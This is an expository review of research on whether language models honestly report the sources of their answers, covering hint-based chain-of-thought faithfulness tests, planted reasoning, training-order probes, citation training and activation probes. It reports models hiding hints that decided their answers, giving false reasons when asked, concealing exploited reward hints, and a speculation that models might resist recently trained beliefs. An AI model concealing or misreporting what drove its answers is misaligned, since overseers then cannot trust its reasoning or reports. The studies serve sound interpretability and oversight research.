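When a model cites a source, it presents its answer as something it read. Models also present answers as their own reasoning, even when the prompt already contained the answer. Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, in which they work through a question before answering it. The chain of thought reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, so a model that credits something in the prompt there is also reporting where the answer came from.

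Chen, Benton and colleagues of Anthropic (2025) tested these accounts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A typical case goes as follows:

1. The model reads a multiple-choice question and answers D.
2. It reads the same question with a hint that the answer is C. The hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours C, or invented metadata that lists C as the answer.
3. If the model now answers C, the case counts. If it still answers D, the case doesn't.
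4. A judge checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, the judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Adding a hint to the prompt is a form of context manipulation. Looking only at cases where the model answered differently without the hint leaves out overdetermined answers, which the model would have given anyway. A real change of answer shows that the answer depended on the hint, but not that the model simply copied it. The hint may have made a weak argument for the hinted answer look convincing, and the model may then have reached the answer through that argument. The answer would then come partly from the prompt and partly from the model's own reasoning.

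### Subtracting changes that happen by chance

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway. In this invented example, two models each answer 1,000 questions with four options:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that moved to the hinted option | 200 | 40 |
| Answers that moved to each of the two other options | 20 | 20 |
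| Estimated changes caused by the hint | 180 | 20 |
| Chains of thought that mention the hint | 90 | 10 |
| Acknowledgement rate without correction | 45% | 25% |
| Acknowledgement rate with correction | 50% | 50% |

The hint didn't cause the changes to the other two options, so those changes show how often answers change by chance. After the correction, the two models mention the hint equally often when it changes their answers. Without the correction, Model B appears to mention it much less often, only because the hint rarely changed its answer. The calculation assumes that chance changes are spread evenly over the options and that a model mentions the hint only when the hint changed its answer.

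Repeated sampling gives a better estimate of how a change to the prompt affects the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt and compared how often a behaviour occurred. Turning off the randomness in a model's output would not be enough, because a trivial change in wording can also change an answer.

### How often models volunteer the hint

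On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where Chen and colleagues judged that the model had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

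The researchers also trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems. They expected that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also report its influences more fully. Claude acknowledged hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

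Both models date from early 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written hint moved the answer to the hinted option. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the chain of thought relied openly on the hint in 69.7% of them. The table shows eight of the models:

| Model | Reasoning credits the hint (judge) | Reasoning mentions the hint (mostly keywords) | Final answer mentions the hint (keywords) |
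|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek R1's rate is almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found, but this doesn't mean R1 improved. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge may have accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the company serving R1 may have updated the model.

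Size explains little of the difference between models. The number of weights a model uses per token accounted for about 7% of the variation, and two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young attributes the differences to training. In the two pairs he compares, the newer model did better than the older one from the same developer, but nobody tested this explanation by varying only the training.

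The last column matters most to users who see only the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B usually credited the hint in its reasoning but never mentioned it in its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 55.4% of 10,506 cases mentioned the hint only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both the reasoning and the answer, and 11.8% in neither. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-8B after training only its reasoning.

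### What the rates depend on

Young's results also vary by kind of hint, and the two scoring methods disagree about which kinds models hide.

| Hint | Cases | Judge | Mostly keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
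| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method accepts any phrase such as "the professor believes" and passes only the remaining cases to a panel of models. In the other method, a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided in every case whether the reasoning depended on the hint. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge didn't think they gave the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. In those cases, a reader can tell from the reasoning that the prompt contained a hint, but not that the answer came from it.

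Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by keywords but seventh by the judge, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks ninth by keywords but third by the judge, although Young describes the ranking of models as stable across the two methods. A single acknowledgement rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how acknowledgement was defined.

Accidental changes probably affect the rates too, because Young counts every switch to the hinted option. In a sixth condition, he moved the target answer to the top of the list without adding any text, and 186 answers changed to it. If about 186 changes in each row of the table were accidental, the true rate for the "earlier conversation" hint would be about 50% rather than 35.5%, while the rate for the stolen answer would rise only to about 84%. These estimates are rough, since being first in the list may itself attract answers.

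Young suggests that training encourages models to reason independently, so they avoid admitting deference to other people's opinions, and that it also encourages them to point out misconduct. But *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found the reverse order, with models acknowledging leaked answers only 1–3% of the time and a user's opinion 17–47% of the time. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude acknowledged the troubling hints more often than its average, while R1 acknowledged them less often than its average. The wording of the hint and the particular model seem to matter at least as much as the general kind of hint.

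*Unspoken Hints* also tested hints that supplied a correct equation, and models acknowledged these more than 80% of the time. Presumably a model has to write down the equation to finish the calculation, whereas it can argue for a supplied final answer without mentioning the hint.

### Asking the model directly

The results so far measure only whether models mention the hint unprompted, not whether they admit using it when asked. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models. In the main experiment, Mehta asked the model after each answer whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning.

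With ordinary instructions, models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 initial responses. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4, 32.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates aren't comparable with Young's because they include trials in which the hint had no effect. In one such trial, metadata gave a wrong meaning for "GDP", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly without mentioning the metadata. The model didn't misreport its source, because the answer didn't come from the metadata.

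When asked afterwards, the models said in 99.4% of these trials that they had noticed the hint. Mehta concludes that the models omit hints deliberately. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it by re-reading the question, and a model can notice a hint without being influenced by it.

Mehta's other figures suggest that models may often deny the hint's influence. In 382 trials, the model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and in 317 of those he records a denial in the follow-up. These can't all be denials of noticing the hint, because all but about 33 follow-up replies confirmed noticing it. If they are denials of influence, the models gave a false report in 83% of these trials. The published results don't show which kind of denial he recorded.

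Telling models in advance to look for hints and report them raised acknowledgement to 100% in the main experiment. However, under the same instruction, 68.2% of responses to questions without a hint were also scored as reporting one. This figure is probably too high, because the scoring looked for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could count "I notice no hints" as a report of one.

Telling the models to report their influences also seemed to change how they answered. In a separate comparison, they chose the hinted wrong option in 53.2% of trials with this instruction and 29.5% without it. The two groups didn't use matched questions, which may explain part of the difference.

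### Putting a reason into the chain of thought

If a model invents a false reason for its answer, researchers can detect this only when they know the real one. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, supplied the reason themselves by writing sentences into the model's chain of thought. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with an item that models almost always include. One case goes as follows:

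1. Without interference, the model lists Albert Einstein.
2. The researchers begin its chain of thought with a sentence saying that it should avoid Einstein. The stated reason is either absurd (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudo-scientific groups have exploited his name).
3. The model continues the reasoning and writes a list without Einstein.
4. The researchers ask why it didn't mention him.

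The dataset has 45,000 responses from three models, with 100 for each request and condition. Without a planted reason, more than 99% of lists contained the expected item.

| Model | Item still listed, absurd reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Admitted absurd reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
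| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually gave some other reason. For Einstein, they said they had wanted to cover a range of fields, or had preferred scientists who did their main work in the 20th century. This is worse than saying nothing, because the user asked for the reason and got a false one.

These rates may understate how often the models admitted using the planted reason. Hao and colleagues counted an admission only if the model gave the planted reason and connected it to its own decision. They also describe asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 responses with a planted reason, including those that still listed the item. If they did, and if every admission came from a list that had changed, DeepSeek R1 admitted the plausible reason in about 63% of the cases where the list changed, rather than 35.3%. The same correction raises its rate for the absurd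 reason only to about 7%, so the main result for absurd reasons still holds.

The model's explanation also depended on where the researchers put the sentence. If it was in the user's message, the model said that the user wanted the item left out, but if it was in the chain of thought, the model treated leaving the item out as its own decision. This fits the prefill experiments, in which models often accepted planted text as their own. It also makes a fully true report hard to define, because the best answer to "why?" would be that someone else wrote the reason.

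### Whether silence is a false report

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything that influenced an answer. They also found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer partly through the written reasoning. In that case the reasoning did help produce the answer, and the account is accurate, though incomplete.

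To separate incomplete accounts from unfaithful ones, one study sampled many chains of thought per question and measured how often at least one in a group mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and groups of 16, at least one did so almost 90% of the time for Gemma 3 4B, but less than half the time for two small Llama models. With hints in metadata or in visual marks, larger groups made little difference.

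The 90% figure offers limited reassurance because a model could reach it even if few of its responses mentioned the hint. If each chain of thought independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a group of 16 would contain at least one mention 89% of the time. A user normally sees one response, and in this example 87% of responses would not mention the hint. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but it doesn't make responses that omit it more informative.

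A chain of thought that omits the hint can also mislead when it looks like a full explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a medical question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to the wrong answer, fish. The model writes a long argument that fish is correct and never mentions the hint. A reader will conclude that the argument led the model to its answer. If the model would have chosen another option without the hint, the reader has missed that the hint was the decisive cause.

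Whether leaving out a hint makes a model's report false depends on what the model has agreed to report. A chain of thought that gives some considerations can omit the hint without saying anything untrue. But when the instructions ask for every influence, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a reply of "none" is false if the model used a hint.

### Training models to say what changed their answer

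Training works well at getting models to mention hints they used. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran a model with and without a hint, then asked a second model to predict from the chain of thought what the first would have answered without the hint. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to say plainly whether the hint had affected its answer, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten version.

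After training, a second model could detect from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning 87% of the hints that influenced its answers on a set of logic questions, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one case, the trained model wrote that taking a husband's last donut was wrong, then said it would answer otherwise to match the user's opinion. The training made the model more open about deferring, but wasn't designed to make it defer less.

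The improvement was much smaller for hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. On a combined score for detection and false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% for hints that favoured an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Qwen3-8B got both parts right in 8.9% of cases before training and 83.4% after it. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, got both right in 58.1%.

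Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence of privileged access. But Qwen could also predict its own answers better by answering the question again as if the hint weren't there, while Llama would have to guess which mistakes Qwen makes. Qwen wouldn't need any record of how it reached its original answer to do this.

The trained models do more than memorise their training labels. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on labels that described its behaviour before training. The training slightly changed how the model responded to hints, so some labels became wrong. In those cases, the model's reports matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its answers close to the original ones.

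Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how thousands of edits to ordinary prompts would affect the models' own behaviour. Such edits can have large effects. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. After the training, the Qwen models were also much better at saying whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training hadn't targeted hints.

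Even so, the trained models only approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8 at predicting their behaviour, though it saw the same transcript and had no access to their internal states. When trained on the same data, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no evidence of privileged access. They also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which would be more useful to someone who doesn't already suspect a particular hint. Those explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

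## Asking when in training a fact was learned

The experiments so far varied the prompt, which can show at most that an answer came from training. A more precise self-report would include when the model learned the fact, or from which document. To check this, researchers have to control the training.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They took 16,000 famous people from a database and wrote questions and answers about when each was born, where they lived, what they did and so on. The model already knew many of these people, so the researchers replaced every name with a random alias such as "sjdhf". The experiment then went as follows:

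1. The researchers split the aliases into six groups of about 2,600.
2. They fine-tuned the model (continued its training on new data) on the first group's questions and answers for five epochs, or passes through the data. They then did the same with each of the other groups in turn.
3. They gave the finished model a kind of question that it had not seen in this training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations.
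4. They trained a probe to tell the aliases of two stages apart, using 80% of the aliases, and tested it on the other 20%.

The training text never mentions the stages, and the aliases are random strings, so the question's wording contains no clue to the answer. The table shows how often the probes were right for each pair of stages, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
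|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 52% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 91% |
| Stage 2 | | 53% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Stage 3 | | | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| Stage 4 | | | | 62% | 78% |
| Stage 5 | | | | | 62% |

The activation probes separated the oldest aliases from the newest with over 90% accuracy but barely separated stage 1 from stage 2, the two earliest stages. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy for the first and last stages fell to about 80%.

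When Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the activations for each stage, the six averages lay roughly along a line in the order of training. The lines from four separate runs, with different aliases and test questions, were nearly parallel. They take this as a sign that the direction existed in the model before they fine-tuned it.

### Teaching the model to name the stage

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether a model could itself report the stage. They took a model trained in two stages instead of six and fine-tuned it further to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this fine-tuning, compared with 50% for guessing.

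The extra training never mentioned the test aliases, so it can't have taught the model which stage they came from. It could only teach the model to turn information it already had into an answer. Information about training can therefore be present in a model that has not yet learned to report it. (Researchers also use this kind of fine-tuning to get models to predict their own behaviour.)

The letters A and B had no meaning until the extra training, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was unable to report the stage beforehand. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether a model can ever use this information without such training. Even after the training, the model seems not to use all of it. In an earlier version of the work, *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, probes on a model trained in two stages were 90% accurate, about ten points higher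 than the model's own reports.

Other research has found a similar gap between the information in a model's activations and what the model can report. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether models could report the location of a change that researchers had made to their activations. Probes could read the location early in pretraining, but the models only learned to report it reliably later. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. One base model with 32 billion weights reported the location correctly 37.7% of the time when the change was at layer 6 and 89.6% at layer 0.

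Training order can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?* describes transformers trained on one class of text for several steps, then on the next. They learned to anticipate which class was coming, although they have no explicit memory of their training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that a model might use information about training order to recognise beliefs that developers had recently trained into it, and perhaps to resist them.

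Because the aliases are random, someone who reads only the question and the model's reply can't do better than 50%. This is one of the few source reports in which the model clearly does better than an outside reader of the transcript. An outsider who could question the model at length might also do well, for example by checking how accurately it answers questions about each person, but nobody has tested this.

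### What the signal records

The signal could record either the first or the last time the model was trained on an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding a seventh stage that repeated the data from an earlier one. The average for the repeated group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, but it would have stayed in place if the signal recorded first exposure.

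If the signal reflected only how recently the model had seen a fact, it should disappear once the model has seen everything equally recently. To test this, the researchers trained the six-stage model for 30 more epochs on all the data mixed together. Accuracy at telling the first stage from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%, or from about 80% to 60% with the natural aliases. Accuracy remained above chance in both cases, so recency doesn't fully explain the signal.

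The average time of all exposures fits better, since it would move after a repeat and would still differ after mixed training. But accuracy changed little after the first few mixed epochs, while the difference in average times should keep shrinking. After 5 mixed epochs, half of an alias's exposures date from its original stage, so the gap between the average times for the first and last stages should be half its original size. After 30, it should be one seventh.

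The amount of training also affects this signal. When one stage lasted 15 epochs instead of 5, its average moved further towards the recent end. A model that relied on the signal might therefore mistake a fact it was trained on heavily long ago for one it learned recently. The researchers didn't test the model's reports in such cases.

The signal also reflects how recently the model saw an alias more than when it learned a particular fact about it. In another experiment, every alias appeared in both of two training stages, but with different questions. In one stage the model might learn when someone was born, and in the other where they lived. Probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal.

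### Whether the model is only judging familiarity

A sceptic could argue that the model has no information about when it learned an alias. It has presumably forgotten some of what it learned in the early stages, so it is more confident about recent aliases, and it may name the later stage whenever its confidence is higher. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a post written in response to the paper, makes a version of this objection. It reports that activations in most of the later layers of Llama-3.2-1B indicate fairly well how strongly the model had predicted the token it has just read (*R*² above 0.6). If the model predicts recent data better, a probe could detect that instead of training order.

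Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested such explanations by balancing the probe's training data. To rule out entropy, for example, one can sort the samples into narrow bands of entropy and discard some until each band has the same number from each stage. A probe trained on the remaining samples can learn very little from entropy. They balanced several statistics at once and compared each resulting probe with one trained on a random subset of the same size. They ran these tests on the two-stage model at the last ten token positions.

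| What they balanced | Effect on the probe, compared with a random subset |
|---|---|
| Size and distribution of the activations | Worse at two or three positions |
| Certainty about the next token | Worse at two positions, by a larger margin |
| How well the model had predicted the preceding tokens | Almost none at most positions |
| Uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations | Worse by several percentage points at most positions |

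The third row is evidence against the post's objection. The probes performed above chance under every control, so no simple measure of confidence explains the whole signal.

Broader familiarity could still explain the result. The direction that separates aliases the model has seen from those it has never seen also puts the six stages in order, and the researchers acknowledge that both may reflect some notion of confidence. The controls apply only to the probes. A probe trained on balanced data has to find something other than confidence, but the model learned to report the stage from unbalanced data and could have used whatever signal was easiest to use. Its 79.8% accuracy may therefore depend more on familiarity than the probe results suggest.

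It is also unclear how much of this applies to ordinary pretraining, where developers usually shuffle the data and a well-known fact appears throughout. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the order of the Pythia and OLMo models' training texts with the probability the finished models gave those texts. Later texts were slightly more probable, and traces of the order remained after a further pass through reshuffled data, much as in the mixed-training experiment. But the correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, order accounts for only about 1% of the variation, so the probability of a single passage is almost useless for working out when the model was trained on it.

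### Naming the document

Developers can also make the source part of what the model learns. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents with their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite the identifier, and tested it on the other half. Each fact appeared in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned the answer from.

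When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those answers. With so many documents, guesses would almost never be right. The identifiers combined the first letters of surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh", so the name in a question revealed part of the identifier. But the model's top ten citations for two people with the same surname hardly overlapped, and with random eight-digit identifiers it still cited the right document 39.8% of the time.

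The model can recall these identifiers as it would a birthday, because Khalifa and colleagues put them in its training text. If they had attached the wrong identifiers, the model would presumably have cited those just as readily. The Llama model's reports about training stages have a different basis, because its training text didn't state which stage an alias belonged to, except for the aliases used to train it to answer that question.

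The method works much less well on realistic documents. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, using document titles as identifiers. One of its document sets was invented after the model's original training, so the model could have learned those facts only from these documents. When the title was repeated after each fact, only 2.5% of citations were correct. Adding a large amount of synthetic text that restated the facts in different ways and gave the model practice linking them to titles raised the figure to 24.4%. These percentages include citations for wrong answers, which Khalifa and colleagues left out, and even the better model answered only 31.9% of the questions correctly.

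A model can also name a document's title from its full text without being able to cite the document as the source of an answer. After many more passes through the invented documents, the model named the right title for 74.6% of them when given the full text, but 6.0% of the time when given only a question and its own answer. With the synthetic text, the rates were 95.2% and 54.2%.

A model can sometimes cite a source correctly without knowing the source. On questions about Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B's citations were right 20.0% of the time with no training on the documents and their titles, and GPT-4.1's were right 23.0% of the time. An article's title is usually its subject, so a model can often guess it from the question. GPT-4.1 scored zero on scientific papers, whose titles are harder to guess. The researchers also counted a Wikipedia citation as right if the article supported the answer,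 whether or not the model had learned the fact there.

### Knowing how much it learned

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can determine how many of its training documents are about a given person. They trained models on the diaries of invented people. Each diary had one to eight numbered entries, and they treated each entry as a separate document. The test was to reproduce all of one person's entries in order, and the models were first trained to do this with other diarists. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no mistakes.

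With 32,000 diarists, OPT-125M answered perfectly 91.9% of the time, Pythia-70M 21.6% and Flan-T5 Small 13.1%. The Flan-T5 Small score is close to the 12.5% expected from a model that can recall every diary entry but not how many there are, and so stops at a random number from one to eight. Larger Pythia and Flan-T5 models did better when they had enough training data.

The successful models show what they know by stopping after the last entry, but they may not have a count to report. A model could recall entries one by one and stop when it finds nothing under the next number. Prato and colleagues didn't ask the models how many entries a person had written.

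## Reading the source from internal states instead of asking

A model that misreports where its answer came from may lack that information, or it may have it and not use it in its report. Probes help separate these cases because they read the model's activations instead of relying on its report. If a probe can identify the source when the model misreports it, the activations contained the information.

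### Probes trained on conflicts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, trained probes on four open models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights. A typical case goes as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model which country Elvis Presley was a citizen of. Whatever it answers counts as its memory, even if the answer is wrong. Suppose it says "the USA".
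2. They choose another country that the model considers very unlikely, such as Japan.
3. The model reads "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan" and then has to complete the same sentence without the last word.
4. If it writes "Japan", the label is "context". If it writes "the USA", the label is "memory". The researchers discard all other answers.
5. A probe learns to predict the label from activations recorded before the model answers.

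They tested each probe on kinds of fact left out of its training, with equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes did best, with about 80% accuracy, on activations from the middle layers at the end of the repeated phrase ("is a citizen of"). At the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false claim, accuracy was at chance for three of the four models and slightly above it for Pythia-1.4B.

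Every one of these prompts contains a claim that conflicts with the model's memory, so "context" always means that the model answered with the claim, and "memory" that it answered with the fact it had learned. A probe could succeed by detecting how plausible the model finds the claim or how strongly it learned the fact, since both affect which answer it gives. The results fit this explanation, because the probes could already predict the label to some extent at the false word, before the model had reached the question and so before there could be any record of which source it used.

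In ordinary use, documents mostly agree with what a model learned in training. A probe trained on conflicts between the two may then have nothing to detect, because the model has no conflicting claim to accept or reject. Brink and colleagues raised this objection and built their training data without conflicts.

### Following one passage through AttriWiki

Their method, AttriWiki, makes only one source available for each answer. They illustrate it with a Wikipedia passage about the Battle of Evesham in 1265, in which Prince Edward led the forces of his father, King Henry III:

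1. A program finds the names in the passage, and GPT-4o-mini picks up to three of them. Here the name is King Henry III.
2. The researchers test whether the model can produce the name without having read it. One test is a dialogue in which Alice can't remember who was king during the battle and Bob tells her. Another is a plain question, and the last is the passage itself, cut off just before the name.
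3. If the model gives the name in any of the tests, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the passage without it. If the model fails all three, the name stays and GPT-4o-mini removes a different one, so both kinds of passage have lost a name.
4. GPT-4o-mini adds the start of a sentence that calls for the name, along the lines of "The king of England during the battle was named".
5. The model completes the sentence and the researchers record its activations. The label is "memory" if the passage no longer contains the name and "context" if it does.

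The label depends on the model, because one model may have learned a name that another hasn't. The procedure produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Even the "memory" answers can depend partly on the passage. The text still says, after Henry's name is removed, that the battle took place in 1265 and that the king's son became Edward I. A model could work out the name from these clues.

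The main probe combines the activations from all layers into one weighted average and then makes a prediction from that:

*h̄* = Σ α<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>

*p* = σ(*w* · *h̄* + *b*)

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the vector of activations at layer ℓ, the weights α<sub>ℓ</sub> add up to 1, and σ turns the result into a probability *p* that the answer came from memory. Training determines α, *w* and *b*. Nearly all the weight went to layers 10 to 24 in models with 28 or 32 layers.

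Brink and colleagues score the probes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two sources. The F1 score for a source combines the share of its cases that the probe finds with the share of the probe's labels for that source that are correct.

| Model | Last layer, first word of the answer | All layers, first word of the answer | All layers, end of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.948 |
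| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 |

Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network raised the score by about 0.01, to a best of 0.96, so the source of these answers is easy to read from the activations.

### What an outside reader could do

The classifiers given only the passages' text scored 0.65–0.67. Passages labeled "memory" had broader vocabulary, such as "countries" and "nationalities", while those labeled "context" had more phrases like "born in". Some of the probes' success may come from the same cues, but the probes did too much better for the passage's subject to explain all of it.

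This baseline is too weak to represent an outside reader, because someone who saw both the passage and the answer could check whether the name is in the passage. By design, it is present in every "context" case and missing from every "memory" case, so this reader would almost never be wrong. The probe may rely on the same difference, because a model's activations are likely to differ when the word it is writing has already appeared in the prompt.

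The tests on other datasets have a similar weakness. Without further training, the probes were right 92–99% of the time on SQuAD, whose questions come with a passage containing the answer, and WebQuestions, whose questions come with no passage. But all the SQuAD answers in this test came from context and all the WebQuestions answers came from memory, so a rule that only checks for a passage would score 100% on both. Brink and colleagues therefore made harder versions of the SQuAD test.

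| Passage | Could the model answer without it? | Expected label | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | No | context | 92–99% |
| Random | Yes | memory | 92% |
| Unrelated, but contains the answer's words | Yes | memory | 72% |
| Contains the answer | Yes | not known | 87% "context" |

The results with random passages show that the probe doesn't output "context" whenever there is a passage. The third row shows that it doesn't rely only on matching words either, although they do cause errors. The neural network version was right only 54% of the time on this test. These figures may slightly understate the probes' accuracy, because the researchers didn't verify that the passages were irrelevant, and seeing the right word could have helped the model answer.

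The last row is the overdetermined case. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually take the answer from the passage when both sources are available. This agrees with the blocking tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, in which the answer depended mainly on the document. But a probe that detects whether a relevant passage contains the answer would give the same result. Since nobody knows the true source of these answers, the 87% isn't a measure of accuracy. It does show that the probe isn't just detecting whether the model knows the fact, because the model knew all of these facts.

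Conflicts are a better check because the answer then shows which source it came from. On conflicts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, the AttriWiki probes scored 0.77–0.81, compared with 0.64–0.76 for probes trained on conflicts. A probe that detected only whether the passage was relevant would always predict "context" here and score about 0.33 if the two sources were equally common. The AttriWiki probes must therefore detect something more, although this could still be whether the answer matches the passage. They also had the advantage of reading the first word of the answer, while Tighidet and colleagues' probes read the end of the prompt.

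Performance on conflicts varied greatly with the subject. For Mistral-7B, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.84 on geographical facts but 0.37 on facts about companies, products and jobs, which is hardly better than always giving the same label. Brink and colleagues explain that their training data contained almost no facts about who owns which product. A signal that reflected only the source of an answer shouldn't depend so much on the answer's subject.

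### Wrong sources and wrong answers

Brink and colleagues also used the probe to study whether taking an answer from the wrong source leads to mistakes. When the answer was in a model's memory and the passage was random, the model should have used memory. Its error rate was up to 70% higher when the probe indicated context instead. When the answer was only in the passage, the model should have used the passage, and errors were about 30% more common when the probe indicated memory. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20% would rise to as much as 34% in the first situation and about 26% in the second.

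The 30% figure is surprisingly low. A model that ignores the passage and tries to answer from memory should almost always be wrong if it never learned the answer. But a 30% increase could bring the error rate close to 100% only if the model was already wrong about 77% of the time when it used the passage. More likely, many of the answers that the probe attributed to memory really came from the passage. Scoring errors may also have reduced the measured difference, because the program could mark "smaller" wrong when the expected answer was "smaller houses". The probe's reading is related to errors, but these figures probably understate how much using the wrong source raises the error rate.

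### Detecting documents from training

A different approach compares the model's internal state with and without the document. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, based it on the psychological idea of reality monitoring. For each layer, they measure how far the document moves the activations along a chosen direction:

shift = (*h*<sub>with</sub> − *h*<sub>without</sub>) · *v*

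The vectors *h* are the activations at the last token, and *v* is the direction in which the difference between the two *h* vectors varied most across a sample of documents. This gives one number per layer. A classifier learns from these numbers and a few measures of how the document changed the output.

Tests on nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen used 250 short Wikipedia passages. A classifier had to distinguish passages that were probably in the model's training data from passages that probably weren't. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model, while methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached only 0.55–0.60.

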